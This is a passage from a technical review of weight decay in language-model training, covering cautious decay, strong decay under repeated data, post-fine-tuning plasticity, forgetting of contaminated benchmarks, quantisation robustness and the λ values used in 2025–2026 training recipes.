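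$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\left(u_t + \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[u_t w_t \ge 0]\,w_t\right)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

In the 338-million-parameter model at 20 TPP, the rule lowered the loss from 3.0136 to 3.0059. The reported gain is more than ten times larger in a one-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens:

| Decay | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
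| None | 2.70 | 2.62 |
| Standard, tuned λ | 2.65 | 2.51 |
| Cautious | 2.56 | 2.42 |
| Applied to random weights, equally often | 2.82 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues included the last row, which applies decay to a random selection of weights, to test whether cautious decay works simply because it is weaker, and they conclude that it does not. But random decay should behave almost exactly like standard decay with a smaller λ, because the randomness it adds is tiny next to the noise in the gradients. Its loss should then be near the values for standard decay and no decay, yet it is 0.11 to 0.12 worse than no decay. Something else may have differed between these runs, which also makes the 0.09 gain from cautious decay less certain.

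In the first two rows, standard decay lowered the loss by 0.05 with AdamW and 0.11 with Muon. Ni and colleagues, by contrast, found no benefit from decay in a model of the same size trained on 96 billion tokens.

The smaller gain at 20 TPP is more believable, and Chen and colleagues found improvements with three optimisers. *IMU-1* (2026), a training recipe for small models, uses the rule. The gain fits the earlier conclusion that decay's pull against the data is a drawback, but cautious decay also lets the weights grow larger, which changes the effective learning rate. Comparing it with standard decay at the same effective learning rate would show how much each effect contributes.

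### Whether this counts against weight decay

These results support the usual explanation of why decay helps, but weaken the case for using it on the main weight matrices. Decay does not seem to have a separate benefit as a penalty. If it did, fixed-norm optimisers should lose that benefit and adding λ = 0.1 to them should restore it, but neither happens.

Setting λ to zero in AdamW or Muon without changing anything else usually raises the loss by 0.02 to 0.03, which is more than a fixed-norm optimiser typically gains over decay. A developer who already has well-tuned decay would gain little by switching to a fixed-norm optimiser. The case for switching is stronger for someone tuning a new model, because the learning rate no longer interacts with λ and carries over better between model sizes.

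Even then, some weight decay may remain. Yuan and colleagues kept λ at 0.1 for the embeddings and other parameters that Hyperball leaves out.

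## What changes when data is repeated

When a model trains on the same text many times, it starts to overfit, and weight decay again serves its original purpose of preventing this. The best λ is then often 10 to 30 times the usual 0.1. Raising λ that far can lower the loss by tenths, compared with hundredths in single-pass training.

### Many passes over 200 million tokens

*Pre-training under infinite compute* studies how low the loss can go when the amount of training text is fixed and compute is unlimited. Its main experiments use 200 million tokens of web text and models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The largest model has seven parameters for every token, whereas a compute-optimal model has one parameter for every 20 tokens.

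The researchers first kept λ at 0.1 and tuned the learning rate and the number of passes for each model. Too many passes raised the loss on unseen text. Larger models helped very little, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model finished with a higher loss than the 600-million-parameter one. A developer might have concluded from these runs that large models aren't worth training on small datasets.

That conclusion would have been wrong, because every increase in size lowered the loss when the researchers tuned λ as well. They adjusted the three settings one at a time until no single change helped. The last column below shows the λ that the Power Lines formula, from the section on the best strength, gives for a run on fresh text with the same length, batch size and learning rate.

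| Parameters | Passes | Learning rate | Tuned λ | Formula's λ for fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.003 | 0.8 | 0.13 |
| 300 million | 16 | 0.003 | 1.6 | 0.09 |
| 600 million | 8 | 0.001 | 3.2 | 0.25 |
| 1.4 billion | 8 | 0.001 | 3.2 | 0.16 |

The tuned values are 6 to 20 times the formula's, so run length, batch size and learning rate can't explain them. (The formula comes from runs of at least 20 tokens per parameter, so only its value for the smallest model is not an extrapolation.)

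The tuned losses follow a simple curve, with $N$ in billions of parameters:

$$L = 3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}$$

The curve levels off at 3.43, compared with a best loss of 3.75 at λ = 0.1. At 1.4 billion parameters the loss is already about 3.47, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on extrapolating to larger models. The researchers estimate that the 1.4-billion-parameter model does as well as the old recipe would with 2.1 times as much text.

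The best λ rises with model size and falls as the amount of unique text grows, staying near 0.8 when both grow in proportion. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also finds that the best λ rises with the number of passes over the data, reaching 1.6 for a 30-million-parameter model. It reports that small models need the largest increase, which can be consistent with the first pattern because it compares models at the same number of tokens per parameter. Under that comparison, a small model trains for far fewer steps, so each step has to shrink the weights more to have the same total effect.

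The averaging picture of AdamW may explain why strong decay prevents memorisation. One pass over the 200 million tokens takes about 760 steps. At the peak learning rate in the tuned 300-million-parameter run, an update keeps only about 3% of its influence one pass later, compared with 93% in the best run at λ = 0.1. With strong decay, the model has lost most of what it learned from a passage before it trains on that passage again. Patterns that many passages share survive because other text keeps reinforcing them, while the chance features of one passage fade. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

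Results for ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained models, also point to overfitting. The best ensembles usually used half as much decay per model and twice as many passes over the data. Each model then overfits more, but the models do so in different ways, so averaging cancels some of the errors and less decay is needed.

### The apparent lead of diffusion models

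Several studies had found that diffusion language models do better than ordinary next-token models when text repeats. Xu and colleagues suspected that the next-token models simply had too little weight decay. They trained both kinds on 100 million unique tokens, with these validation losses:

| Model and decay | 140 million | 257 million | 664 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token, λ = 0.1 | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
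| Diffusion, λ = 0.1 | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
| Next-token, strong decay | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Diffusion, strong decay | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |

At λ = 0.1, the diffusion models have much lower loss than the next-token models. With strong decay (λ of 0.8 or 1.6), that lead disappears, and the next-token models have the lower loss at every size. This doesn't necessarily make them better, because the loss reported for a diffusion model is only an upper limit on its true loss.

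The drop from 3.88 to 3.42 in the 257-million-parameter model isn't due to decay alone, because the strong-decay recipe also had a learning rate five times as high and twice as many passes. The diffusion models give a cleaner test, since only λ changed. Their loss fell by 0.07, 0.12 and 0.29, in order of increasing model size. For next-token models, the 200-million-token experiments are more informative, because the researchers tuned the learning rate at λ = 0.1 too. Tuning decay still lowered the loss by about 0.3.

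Xu and colleagues also tested random masking (see the section on dropout), which lowered the next-token models' loss by only 0.006 to 0.03 when added to strong weight decay.

The two experiments by Ni and colleagues described earlier offer the closest comparison between fresh and repeated text. Weight decay gave no benefit on 96 billion fresh tokens, but when training made 96 passes through one billion tokens, removing it badly damaged the next-token model's loss and benchmark scores. Model size and training length were the same, so repetition must account for the difference.

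Removing weight decay barely affected their diffusion model, though it finished slightly better with decay. This is compatible with the large gains in the table. The 664-million-parameter diffusion model there had a tenth as much unique text, and at λ = 0.1 it reached its lowest loss only after 141 passes. Their run of 96 passes over one billion tokens may have ended before overfitting became serious.

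In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) varied only λ while training a 0.6-billion-parameter next-token model for 120 passes over three billion tokens. At λ = 0.1, the validation loss began to rise after about 28 passes. Raising λ to 0.3 helped, and raising it to 0.5 helped further. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 46.8% at λ = 0.1 and 50.0% at λ = 0.5. A diffusion model averaged 48.1%.

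The experiments did not include weight decay above 0.5, so the best value may be higher. The batches were also very large, at about eight million tokens, and would need more decay even on fresh text, so some of the gain may be unrelated to overfitting. Dropout of 0.1 in the feed-forward layers did better still, at 51.3%, although constant dropout raises the loss in single-pass training.

### Where the two settings part

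*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) compares the same models trained with weak and strong decay, on both fresh and repeated text, to find out when strong decay starts to help. The models had 15 million to one billion parameters and were trained on 50 million to six billion unique tokens for up to 16 passes, with the same learning rate throughout.

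They described the results with a standard formula for single-pass loss plus a penalty for repetition:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the total number of training tokens, $U$ the number of unique tokens, and $R$ the number of passes after the first. $E$ is the loss that an infinitely large model would reach with infinite fresh text. $P$ measures how much a model overfits per extra pass. Separate fits for each λ gave:

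| λ | $E$ | $P$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.84 | 0.0231 |
| 0.5 | 1.91 | 0.0129 |
| 1.0 | 2.05 | 0.0071 |
| 3.0 | 2.79 | 0.0008 |

Increasing λ from 0.1 to 1.0 cuts the overfitting coefficient by about 70% but raises the loss the model could reach on fresh text, a standard trade-off for a regulariser. For a 250-million-parameter model trained for one pass over 20 tokens per parameter, the fitted increase in loss is about 0.03 for λ = 0.5 and 0.14 for λ = 1.0.

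How much λ = 1.0 harms a single-pass run depends on the other settings. Lovelace and colleagues used small batches of about 65,000 tokens, for which the Power Lines formula gives a best λ of roughly 0.3 in this example. In other single-pass runs, such as those Han and colleagues did with four-billion-parameter models, λ = 1.0 isn't too strong. Single-pass and repeated-data training therefore differ in how far repetition raises the best λ, and no single value of λ separates them.

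A more detailed version of the formula, in which the damage from each extra pass increases, fits the runs better. It gives the following losses for a 250-million-parameter model with 200 million unique tokens:

| Passes | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| 2 | 3.55 | 3.56 |
| 4 | 3.31 | 3.34 |
| 8 | 3.21 | 3.20 |
| 16 | 3.40 | 3.18 |

These are predictions, and the differences up to eight passes are too small to rely on. After that, the difference between the two settings is clear. With λ = 0.1 the model loses much of what it had gained, while with λ = 1.0 it still improves slightly.

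The boundary can also be expressed in compute. With 100 million unique tokens, λ = 0.5 overtakes 0.1 at $3.5 \times 10^{17}$ operations, and λ = 1.0 overtakes 0.5 at $1.1 \times 10^{18}$. With 400 million, the crossovers come at $2.7 \times 10^{18}$ and $1.4 \times 10^{19}$. A single compute-optimal pass over $U$ unique tokens, with one parameter per 20 tokens, would take $0.3\,U^2$ operations, which is $3 \times 10^{15}$ for the smaller dataset and $4.8 \times 10^{16}$ for the larger. So λ = 0.5 overtakes 0.1 at roughly 60 to 120 times the compute of that single pass, and λ = 1.0 overtakes 0.5 at about 300 to 370 times.

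Lovelace and colleagues checked the predictions with new runs, using the model size and number of passes that the formula gave for each λ. The table shows the perplexities with 250 million unique tokens.

| Compute (operations) | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| $3 \times 10^{18}$ | 23.38 | 22.93 |
| $5 \times 10^{18}$ | 22.91 | 21.66 |
| $1 \times 10^{19}$ | 23.13 | 20.34 |

Tripling the compute lowered the perplexity by 2.6 at λ = 1.0 but barely improved it at λ = 0.1. The difference in the last row is equivalent to 0.13 in loss.

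The number of passes does not determine the boundary by itself, because the penalty also depends on $N/U$. Take a one-billion-parameter model trained for four passes at λ = 0.1. With 20 billion unique tokens, the simple formula gives a penalty of

$$0.0231 \times 3 \times \frac{1}{20} \approx 0.003$$

With only 200 million unique tokens, the penalty would be 0.35. Four passes over a large corpus are therefore almost as good as fresh text, so there is little reason to raise the weight decay λ.

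### Tenths against hundredths

The repeated-data studies mostly start from λ = 0.1, so their gains add to whatever ordinary decay already provides. The gains are still about 0.3 with 200 million tokens, 0.07 to 0.29 for the diffusion models, and 0.13 in the largest of the checks with 250 million tokens. The usual gain in single-pass training is 0.02 to 0.03. The repeated-data gains far exceed the random variation between runs.

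The gap between the two settings grows with the amount of repetition. Because of this gap, a large benefit from decay on repeated text can't be used to predict its benefit on fresh text, or the λ that a single-pass run needs.

*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that smaller batches also work better when data is repeated, probably because their noisier gradients act as a regulariser. With smaller batches and other changes, such as cutting the documents into new sequences on each pass, a 1.5-billion-parameter model kept improving for 32 passes instead of 20, and a 153-million-parameter model for 240 instead of 112.

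Strong decay is also less useful when training starts from a pretrained model. *Pre-training under infinite compute* reports that repeating the text helped but decay did not when a three-billion-parameter Llama model was trained further on four billion tokens of mathematical text. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) finds that decay has only a small and noisy effect when fine-tuning on limited data. One possible reason is that strong decay erases what the model learned in pretraining, which the new text does little to reinforce.

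### Which limit binds in 2026

Researchers disagree about how close pretraining is to running out of data. According to *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, from October 2026, most language-model pretraining still assumes a single pass over the data, with compute as the limit. Xu and colleagues expect pretraining to become data-limited. Lovelace and colleagues say it already is, citing developers who filter their text heavily and repeat the best parts. None of the three papers measures how often the developers of the largest models repeat their text.

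Pretraining is becoming limited by data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* cites estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold each year and the supply of web text by 3%. If the number of tokens per parameter stays constant, using four times the compute requires twice the tokens. A developer who already used all the available text would therefore have to nearly double the number of passes over it each year.

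Raw text is still plentiful, however. The public DCLM pool, from which two of these studies drew their data, contains 240 trillion tokens, while Alibaba trained its small Qwen3-0.6B model on 36 trillion, according to Gao and colleagues. High-quality text is in short supply, especially in mathematics, code and less common languages.

In 2026, general pretraining is probably still limited mainly by compute, with specialised parts of it already limited by data. A few passes over a very large corpus would not change the choice of λ much, if the penalty formula holds beyond the one-billion-parameter models it is based on. The formula does not cover a small collection of mathematics or code that a developer repeats many times within an otherwise fresh corpus. The model could overfit that collection while its overall loss still looked normal, and raising λ to prevent this would also affect what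 the model learns from the fresh text.

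## Effects that pretraining loss does not show

Before releasing a pretrained model, developers usually fine-tune it, training it further on examples of the behaviour they want, and often compress it so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Models with the same pretraining loss can differ after these stages. In the most thorough test so far, stronger weight decay in pretraining gave better results after fine-tuning, sometimes even when it had raised the pretraining loss.

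### Fine-tuning models that differ in weight decay

Han and colleagues define plasticity as a pretrained model's ability to learn from further training. They took five groups of Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models from the pretraining sweep described earlier, with several values of λ in each group. They then fine-tuned each model on a task and tested it on that task. Despite its name, OLMo-2 1B has 1.5 billion parameters, so its run at 140 TPP used 210 billion tokens.

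The fine-tuning covered twelve tasks:

- Six reasoning tasks, in which the model learns to write out its steps before answering. They cover mathematics, medicine, biomedical research, reading comprehension and academic subjects, with 54,000 to 395,000 training examples each.
- Five tests of language understanding and common sense (HellaSwag, Winogrande, PiQA, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge), with 1,100 to 40,000 examples each.
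- One safety task, which mixes 20,000 ordinary instructions with 300 to 2,000 safety-related ones. A separate model then rates the harmfulness of the answers to 100 harmful prompts.

For each question in the reasoning tasks, Han and colleagues scored one answer generated without randomness and sixteen sampled at random. From the samples, they calculated how often the majority answer, the answer a scoring model rated highest, and at least one of the sixteen were correct. They also recorded the scoring model's average rating and, for questions with at least one correct sample, the share of samples that were correct.

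Models pretrained with λ above 0.1 did better on all three kinds of task, as long as their pretraining loss was still reasonable. The table gives the best λ for the reasoning tasks. The last column gives the λ for the lowest pretraining loss, calculated with the Power Lines formula from each group's learning rate, batch size and training length.

| Model | TPP | Best λ for pretraining loss | Best λ after fine-tuning | Formula's λ for pretraining loss |
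|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 0.5B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama-2 1B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama-2 4B | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In four of the five groups, the best λ after fine-tuning was higher than the best λ for pretraining loss. Each difference is only one step on the grid of λ values whose models Han and colleagues fine-tuned, and they had one pretrained model per setting. No group is therefore convincing by itself, but the agreement between groups is better evidence.

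These models had low peak learning rates (0.00015 to 0.0004) and batches of one to two million tokens, so a λ of 1.0 is less extreme than it sounds. According to the formula, the default of 0.1 was far too low for the 20 TPP runs, even for minimizing pretraining loss alone. Part of the gain at 20 TPP may therefore come from a better base model. In the three smaller groups, raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 also increased average accuracy on the five tests of language understanding by about one percentage point before fine-tuning.

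### A worse base model that fine-tunes better

The result at 140 TPP is more surprising, because there stronger decay made the base model worse.

| λ | Pretraining loss | Average accuracy before fine-tuning | Reasoning after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.609 | 61% | Lowest of the three |
| 0.3 | 2.621 | 60% | Highest |
| 1.0 | 2.706 | 56% | In between |

Raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 increased the pretraining loss by 0.098, three to five times the reduction that weight decay usually gives, but the model did better on reasoning after fine-tuning. Choosing λ by pretraining loss would have selected the worst of these three models for reasoning after fine-tuning.

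It is hard to say how much better the other two were, because Han and colleagues plot the fine-tuned scores and describe the improvement as noticeable but do not state it in percentage points. The increase in pretraining loss is therefore known more precisely than the improvement after fine-tuning.

The baseline in this comparison, the model with λ = 0.1, came from an earlier study, while Han and colleagues trained the other models themselves. Any other difference between the two projects would therefore look like an effect of weight decay. The four-billion-parameter Llama-2 group has the same problem, but the other three groups do not.

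### Whether the fine-tuning step size explains the gain

Stronger decay leaves a model with smaller weights, so a given learning rate changes them by a larger fraction during fine-tuning. If the weights have settled at $\sqrt{\eta/2\lambda}$, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 shrinks them by a factor of 1.7, which has the same effect as multiplying the fine-tuning rate by 1.7. The model trained with the default λ of 0.1 might therefore seem less plastic only because its fine-tuning rate was too low.

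Han and colleagues ran a sweep that helps to rule this out at 20 TPP. They fine-tuned four OLMo-2 models, pretrained with λ from 0.1 to 1.0, on two reasoning datasets with 27 combinations of learning rate, batch size and fine-tuning decay, for 216 runs in total. Models with stronger pretraining decay did better both on average and when each model used its own best combination. The learning rates covered a sixfold range, while the formula predicts at most a 3.2-fold difference in weight size.

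They also pretrained nine OLMo-2 models with three values of λ and three learning rates, then fine-tuned each on all six reasoning tasks. Stronger decay gave better results at every pretraining learning rate. But both sweeps used models trained at 20 TPP, so step size could still explain some of the result at 140 TPP.

Step size matters a great deal when a model has to learn a new vocabulary. *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches* tests this by discarding a pretrained model's embedding tables, freezing the rest of the network and training new tables for 300 steps. Its small networks were pretrained with or without weight decay on the input table and on the gains on each block's output. When only the gains had decay, as in OLMo 2, a standard fixed learning rate for the new table gave a loss 0.228 higher than a rate scaled to the size of the old table. When the old table had decay too,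 the difference was 0.017.

The upper layers had adapted to the statistics of the old table, so starting from a table of random numbers was worse than starting from the old rows in shuffled order. Decaying the table also reduced this disadvantage, from 0.181 to 0.048 on tokens that had already occurred in the passage.

But decaying the table also raised pretraining loss by 0.04 to 0.06. Training stopped while the learning rate was still at 65% of its peak. Runs with decay often have higher loss at that stage, so the final increase might be smaller. A developer can also avoid the increase by not decaying the table, scaling the new table's learning rate to the size of the old one, and sampling the new rows from a distribution with the old rows' mean and covariance.

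For new embeddings, better fine-tuning settings can replace much of the benefit of decay. The reasoning gains may not be replaceable this way, since they persisted across a sweep of those settings. A useful further test would be to fine-tune two models pretrained with the same effective learning rate, one with decay and one without. If the model without decay learned equally well, the benefit would come from the pretraining schedule rather than from decay.

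### Larger models and reinforcement learning

Han and colleagues tried only three values of λ (0, 0.1 and 1.0) for their largest model, which has four billion parameters. Their longest run, at 140 TPP, is short compared with many modern ones. They suggest that the best λ for fine-tuning may keep falling as training gets longer, and that a lower pretraining loss may matter more than plasticity for very large or heavily overtrained models.

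The experiments also used only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written answers, with three passes over each dataset. Modern assistants usually also go through a long stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training reinforces the ones that score well. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn*, list models trained heavily this way as an open question.

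Either result is plausible. Reinforcement learning depends on the model sometimes producing a correct answer, and stronger decay raised the chance that at least one of sixteen samples was correct. But the default model might catch up during a much longer second stage.

Models with more plasticity can also forget more. Han and colleagues retested the fine-tuned models on the five language-understanding benchmarks. The models that had learned the reasoning tasks best also tended to score higher on these benchmarks, but some had lost more of their earlier accuracy.

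### Representations and attention

Han and colleagues looked for changes inside the models that might explain the gain. They passed short texts through each pretrained model and trained linear classifiers on the last token's vector at a given layer. One classifier separated positive from negative film reviews, and another sorted news articles into four topics. The classifiers were generally more accurate for models trained with stronger weight decay, at every layer and in all five groups.

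This suggests that decay makes useful information easier to read out, so the model has less to learn during fine-tuning. A lower pretraining loss cannot explain the pattern at 140 TPP, where stronger decay raised the loss. Classifier accuracy also correlated strongly with performance after fine-tuning, but the researchers acknowledge that this does not show that better representations caused the improvement, because they could not change the representations while keeping everything else fixed.

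The attention results of Han and colleagues revise the earlier finding by Kobayashi and colleagues that weight decay lowers the rank of attention layers and can damage language models. Han and colleagues measured the share of a matrix's singular values, counted from the largest down, needed to reach 95% of their sum. At λ = 1.0, this share was about half as large for the query-key product but hardly changed for the product that carries content.

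In the OLMo-2 models at 20 TPP, lower rank was associated with better results up to λ = 0.6, both before and after fine-tuning. Results worsened only with much stronger decay. In the Llama-2 models, performance dropped sharply and the rank of the content product collapsed when λ rose above 1.0. Moderate compression of the query-key product therefore seems harmless. Han and colleagues conjecture that it helps by keeping the model from fitting noise in the pretraining text, but they did not test this separately from the other effects of decay.

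### Less overfitting where there was no gap

Han and colleagues also report that stronger decay reduces overfitting to the training data. This result and the near-zero generalisation gap in single-pass training are based on different training losses, so they do not necessarily conflict.

The usual training curve scores each batch $x_t$ while it is still new to the model. Han and colleagues instead run the finished model, with weights $w_T$, over its training text again:

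$$\text{gap} = L_{\text{val}}(w_T) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(w_T; x_t)$$

By the end of a single pass, the model has trained on every batch once and may remember something of each. That memory lowers its loss on the training text but need not raise its loss on unseen text. The training and validation curves can therefore coincide even if the final model has a lower loss on the text it trained on than on unseen text.

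Viewing AdamW's weights as a moving average of past updates explains why decay would narrow the gap. With the schedule used for OLMo-2 at 20 TPP, an update made halfway through training keeps about 92% of its direct influence at λ = 0.1 and about 43% at λ = 1.0. The model therefore retains less of any particular passage at the higher decay.

In these runs, this gap kept shrinking up to λ = 1.0, but validation loss was lowest at λ = 0.6, so a narrower gap does not mean a better base model. Forgetting details of the old text might still make room for new learning, which would fit the results after fine-tuning, but the evidence is again only correlational.

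### Forgetting benchmark questions

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) studied forgetting more directly. Benchmark questions often leak into pretraining text and can inflate a model's scores. To measure how long this effect lasts, they inserted questions from seven benchmarks into the training data.

In one experiment, the training data for a 124-million-parameter model included benchmark questions between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, with some repeated 144 times. After another 12.5 billion tokens of text without those questions, the model did no better on them than on questions it had never been trained on. For OLMo-7B, including questions four times in the training data raised accuracy on them by 17 percentage points, and 25,000 further training steps removed 87% of that increase.

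Stronger weight decay made models forget faster. The share of an old update that survives decay is the product of $(1-\eta\lambda)$ over all later steps, but models forgot the questions faster than decay alone would explain. New updates can evidently overwrite old ones, so forgetting does not require decay. The product still gives a rough upper limit on what remains. Bordt and colleagues used it to estimate that Meta's Llama 3 405B has forgotten the data from the start of its training.

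Faster forgetting makes contaminated benchmark scores more trustworthy. It is less clearly good for the model, since it would presumably also erase useful facts that appear only a few times in the training data.

### Storing the weights in fewer bits

Quantisation stores a trained model's weights with fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16, which saves memory and can speed up the model but usually raises its loss. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, measured the relative increase:

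$$\text{quantisation error} = \frac{L(\text{quantised model})}{L(\text{original model})} - 1$$

One study trained small language models with different values of the weight-decay coefficient λ, keeping other settings the same. Among models with similar loss before quantisation, those trained with stronger decay had lower error at both 3 and 4 bits. Changing the learning rate had a larger effect. The study applied λ independently of the learning rate, whereas PyTorch multiplies the two, so the study's λ values do not carry over to PyTorch.

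Smaller weights alone do not explain the benefit, because quantisation usually divides the weights into groups and sets the spacing between allowed values according to the largest weight in each group. Halving every weight also halves the spacing, so the relative rounding error stays the same. Outliers matter more because a single large weight widens the spacing for its whole group. For example, in a 4-bit format with seven steps on either side of zero, if the largest weight in a group is 0.07, the spacing is 0.01 and a weight of 0.03 is stored exactly. If the largest weight is 0.7, the spacing is 0.1 and the 0.03 rounds to zero.

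Extreme activation values cause similar problems when a developer quantises activations too. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ahmadian and colleagues in which weight decay limited these values.

Their own results suggest another explanation, that decay may lower quantisation error by keeping the effective learning rate higher. Higher learning rates lowered the error and left the model in a flatter part of the loss landscape, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less. In SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, the error stayed fairly constant for most of the 11 trillion training tokens and then rose sharply as the learning rate fell. However, the flatness measurements compared learning rates, not values of λ. If two values of λ give about the same pretraining loss, a developer who plans to quantise the model has some reason to choose the larger one.

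## What published training recipes do

Most large language models with a published recipe use weight decay, usually with λ = 0.1. OpenAI set that value for GPT-3 in 2020, and later developers have largely kept it while changing the optimiser, batch size and training length. K2-Horizon and Inkling, both released in 2026, instead use weight decay set by a rule.

### Where 0.1 came from

OpenAI said it used a weight decay of 0.1 in GPT-3 to provide "a small amount of regularization". D'Angelo and colleagues later found almost no generalisation gap for regularisation to reduce, but by then other developers had adopted the value, including Meta for Llama. Han and colleagues call 0.1 "a kind of default" and cite GPT-3, Llama and OLMo as examples.

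In 2022, Google trained PaLM with weight decay proportional to the square of the current learning rate, so decay weakened quickly as the rate fell. Inkling's developers used a similar rule in 2026.

All of these models used weight decay, not an L2 penalty. Xiao lists GPT-3, PaLM, Chinchilla, Llama-2 and DeepSeek-V2 as flagship models trained without a penalty. Arithmetic supports this for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. If its gradient had a norm of 1, spread evenly, the typical gradient for one weight would be about 0.0000024. A penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 would add 0.001 to the gradient of a weight of size 0.01. That is about 400 times as much as the data contributes, so the model could hardly have learned anything.

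### Recipes from 2025 and 2026

The table gives the settings for the main weight matrices. Most of these are mixture-of-experts models, and the brackets show how many parameters process each token.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Optimiser | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 355 billion (32 billion) | 22 trillion | Muon | 0.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | 15.5 trillion | Muon | 0.1 |
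| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion (13 billion) | 32 trillion | Muon | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | 33 trillion | Muon | 0.1 |
| Inkling | 975 billion (41 billion) | 45 trillion | Muon | Tied to the squared learning rate; coefficient not on the model card |
| K2-Horizon 0.9B | 0.9 billion | 5 trillion | AdamW | 0.10 |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 32 billion | 22 trillion | AdamW | 0.06 |
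| K2-Horizon 375B | 375 billion (23 billion) | 15 trillion | AdamW | 0.073 |

The figures for GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 come from a comparison by Apte, and those for the DeepSeek models come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Apte observes that developers of open mixture-of-experts models have moved from AdamW to Muon since 2025. K2-Horizon, from November 2026, is an exception.

Rescaling Muon's updates has helped developers keep λ = 0.1 when moving from AdamW. Muon's raw updates differ in size from AdamW's, so DeepSeek's developers rescale each one until its typical entry is 0.18, which lets them reuse AdamW's learning rate. They use λ = 0.1 with both optimisers and list it among the other constants of the training setup without giving a reason. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026), a study of how to carry settings from small mixture-of-experts models to large ones, uses nearly the same rescaling so that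 both the learning rate and λ carry over.

Developers also reuse settings from earlier models. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a model with twice as many parameters as GLM-4.5, trained with a new learning-rate schedule but otherwise the same settings, presumably including λ = 0.1.

### The same λ with different amounts of decay

Two models trained with the same λ can differ in total decay, which is ηλ times the number of steps, or 1/τ, where τ is the averaging timescale. The table lists the total decay for four runs that all used λ = 0.1, calculated from the peak learning rate.

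| Run | Peak learning rate | Steps | Total decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.0002 | about 350,000 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.00027 | about 420,000 | 11 |
| K2-Horizon 0.9B | 0.0008 | 600,000 | 48 |
| Apte's largest model | 0.0048 | 376,000 | 180 |

These totals are somewhat misleading because the learning-rate schedules differ. The DeepSeek runs kept the learning rate at its peak for most of training. The last two runs lowered it along a cosine curve to a tenth of the peak, so they applied only a little over half the total shown. Even with that correction, Apte's run applied about 14 times as much weight decay as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

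Apte chose 0.1 to match the recipes of large open models. But his peak learning rate was 24 times DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, so the same λ produced a very different run. This probably explains why his baseline appeared to have far too much decay (see the section on the best strength). A developer copying a recipe's decay should copy the total, or τ, and calculate λ from it.

### Setting λ from the averaging timescale

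The developers of K2-Horizon, a family of open-source models, did roughly this. *K2-Horizon* (2026) cites Wang and Aitchison and the Power Lines study, and defines τ in the same way. For four of the models, with between 3.7 and 36 billion parameters, the developers used small experiments to choose a timescale and then scaled it as

$$\tau \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{TPP}}}$$

For the 32-billion-parameter model, the peak learning rate was 0.00015 and training took 1.1 million steps. With λ = 0.06, total decay is 9.9, so τ is about 0.10.

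All four models have the same λ, although their peak learning rates range from 0.00015 to 0.0004. Because the models trained on the same number of tokens with the same batch size, the rule requires total decay to be proportional to $\sqrt{\text{TPP}}$, and therefore to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for a model with $N$ active parameters. The developers also set the learning rate roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, which changes total decay by the right amount without any change in λ. A single λ for a whole family of models can therefore be reasonable, but only if the learning rate, batch size and number of tokens vary in this way.

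The largest model's λ of 0.073 is about half what the same rule gives for its learning rate and training length.

The decay in K2-Horizon is also weaker than the value from the Power Lines formula, by a factor of about three for the 32-billion-parameter model. Much of the difference comes from the learning-rate schedule. Bergsma and colleagues lowered the rate linearly to zero, which halves the actual decay for a given τ, while K2-Horizon's developers kept it at its peak until the end of pretraining for all but the smallest model.

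Weight decay is normally a poor fit for a constant learning rate, since runs with decay tend to outperform runs without it only when the rate falls. K2-Horizon's developers first trained at a constant rate. They then averaged the last few checkpoints of each model, which removes some of the noise, and lowered the rate to a tenth of its peak over about 1.1 trillion further tokens.

### Tying decay to the squared learning rate

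Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling in July 2026. The lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives the model's size but not its optimiser or weight decay. According to Raschka, who reviewed the release, the developers trained the large matrices with Muon and coupled weight decay to the square of the learning rate.

This rule changes how the weights behave when the learning rate falls. Suppose that decay removes a fraction $k\eta^2$ of each weight per step, and that each update has typical size $\eta$ and is unrelated to the weights. The weights stop growing when

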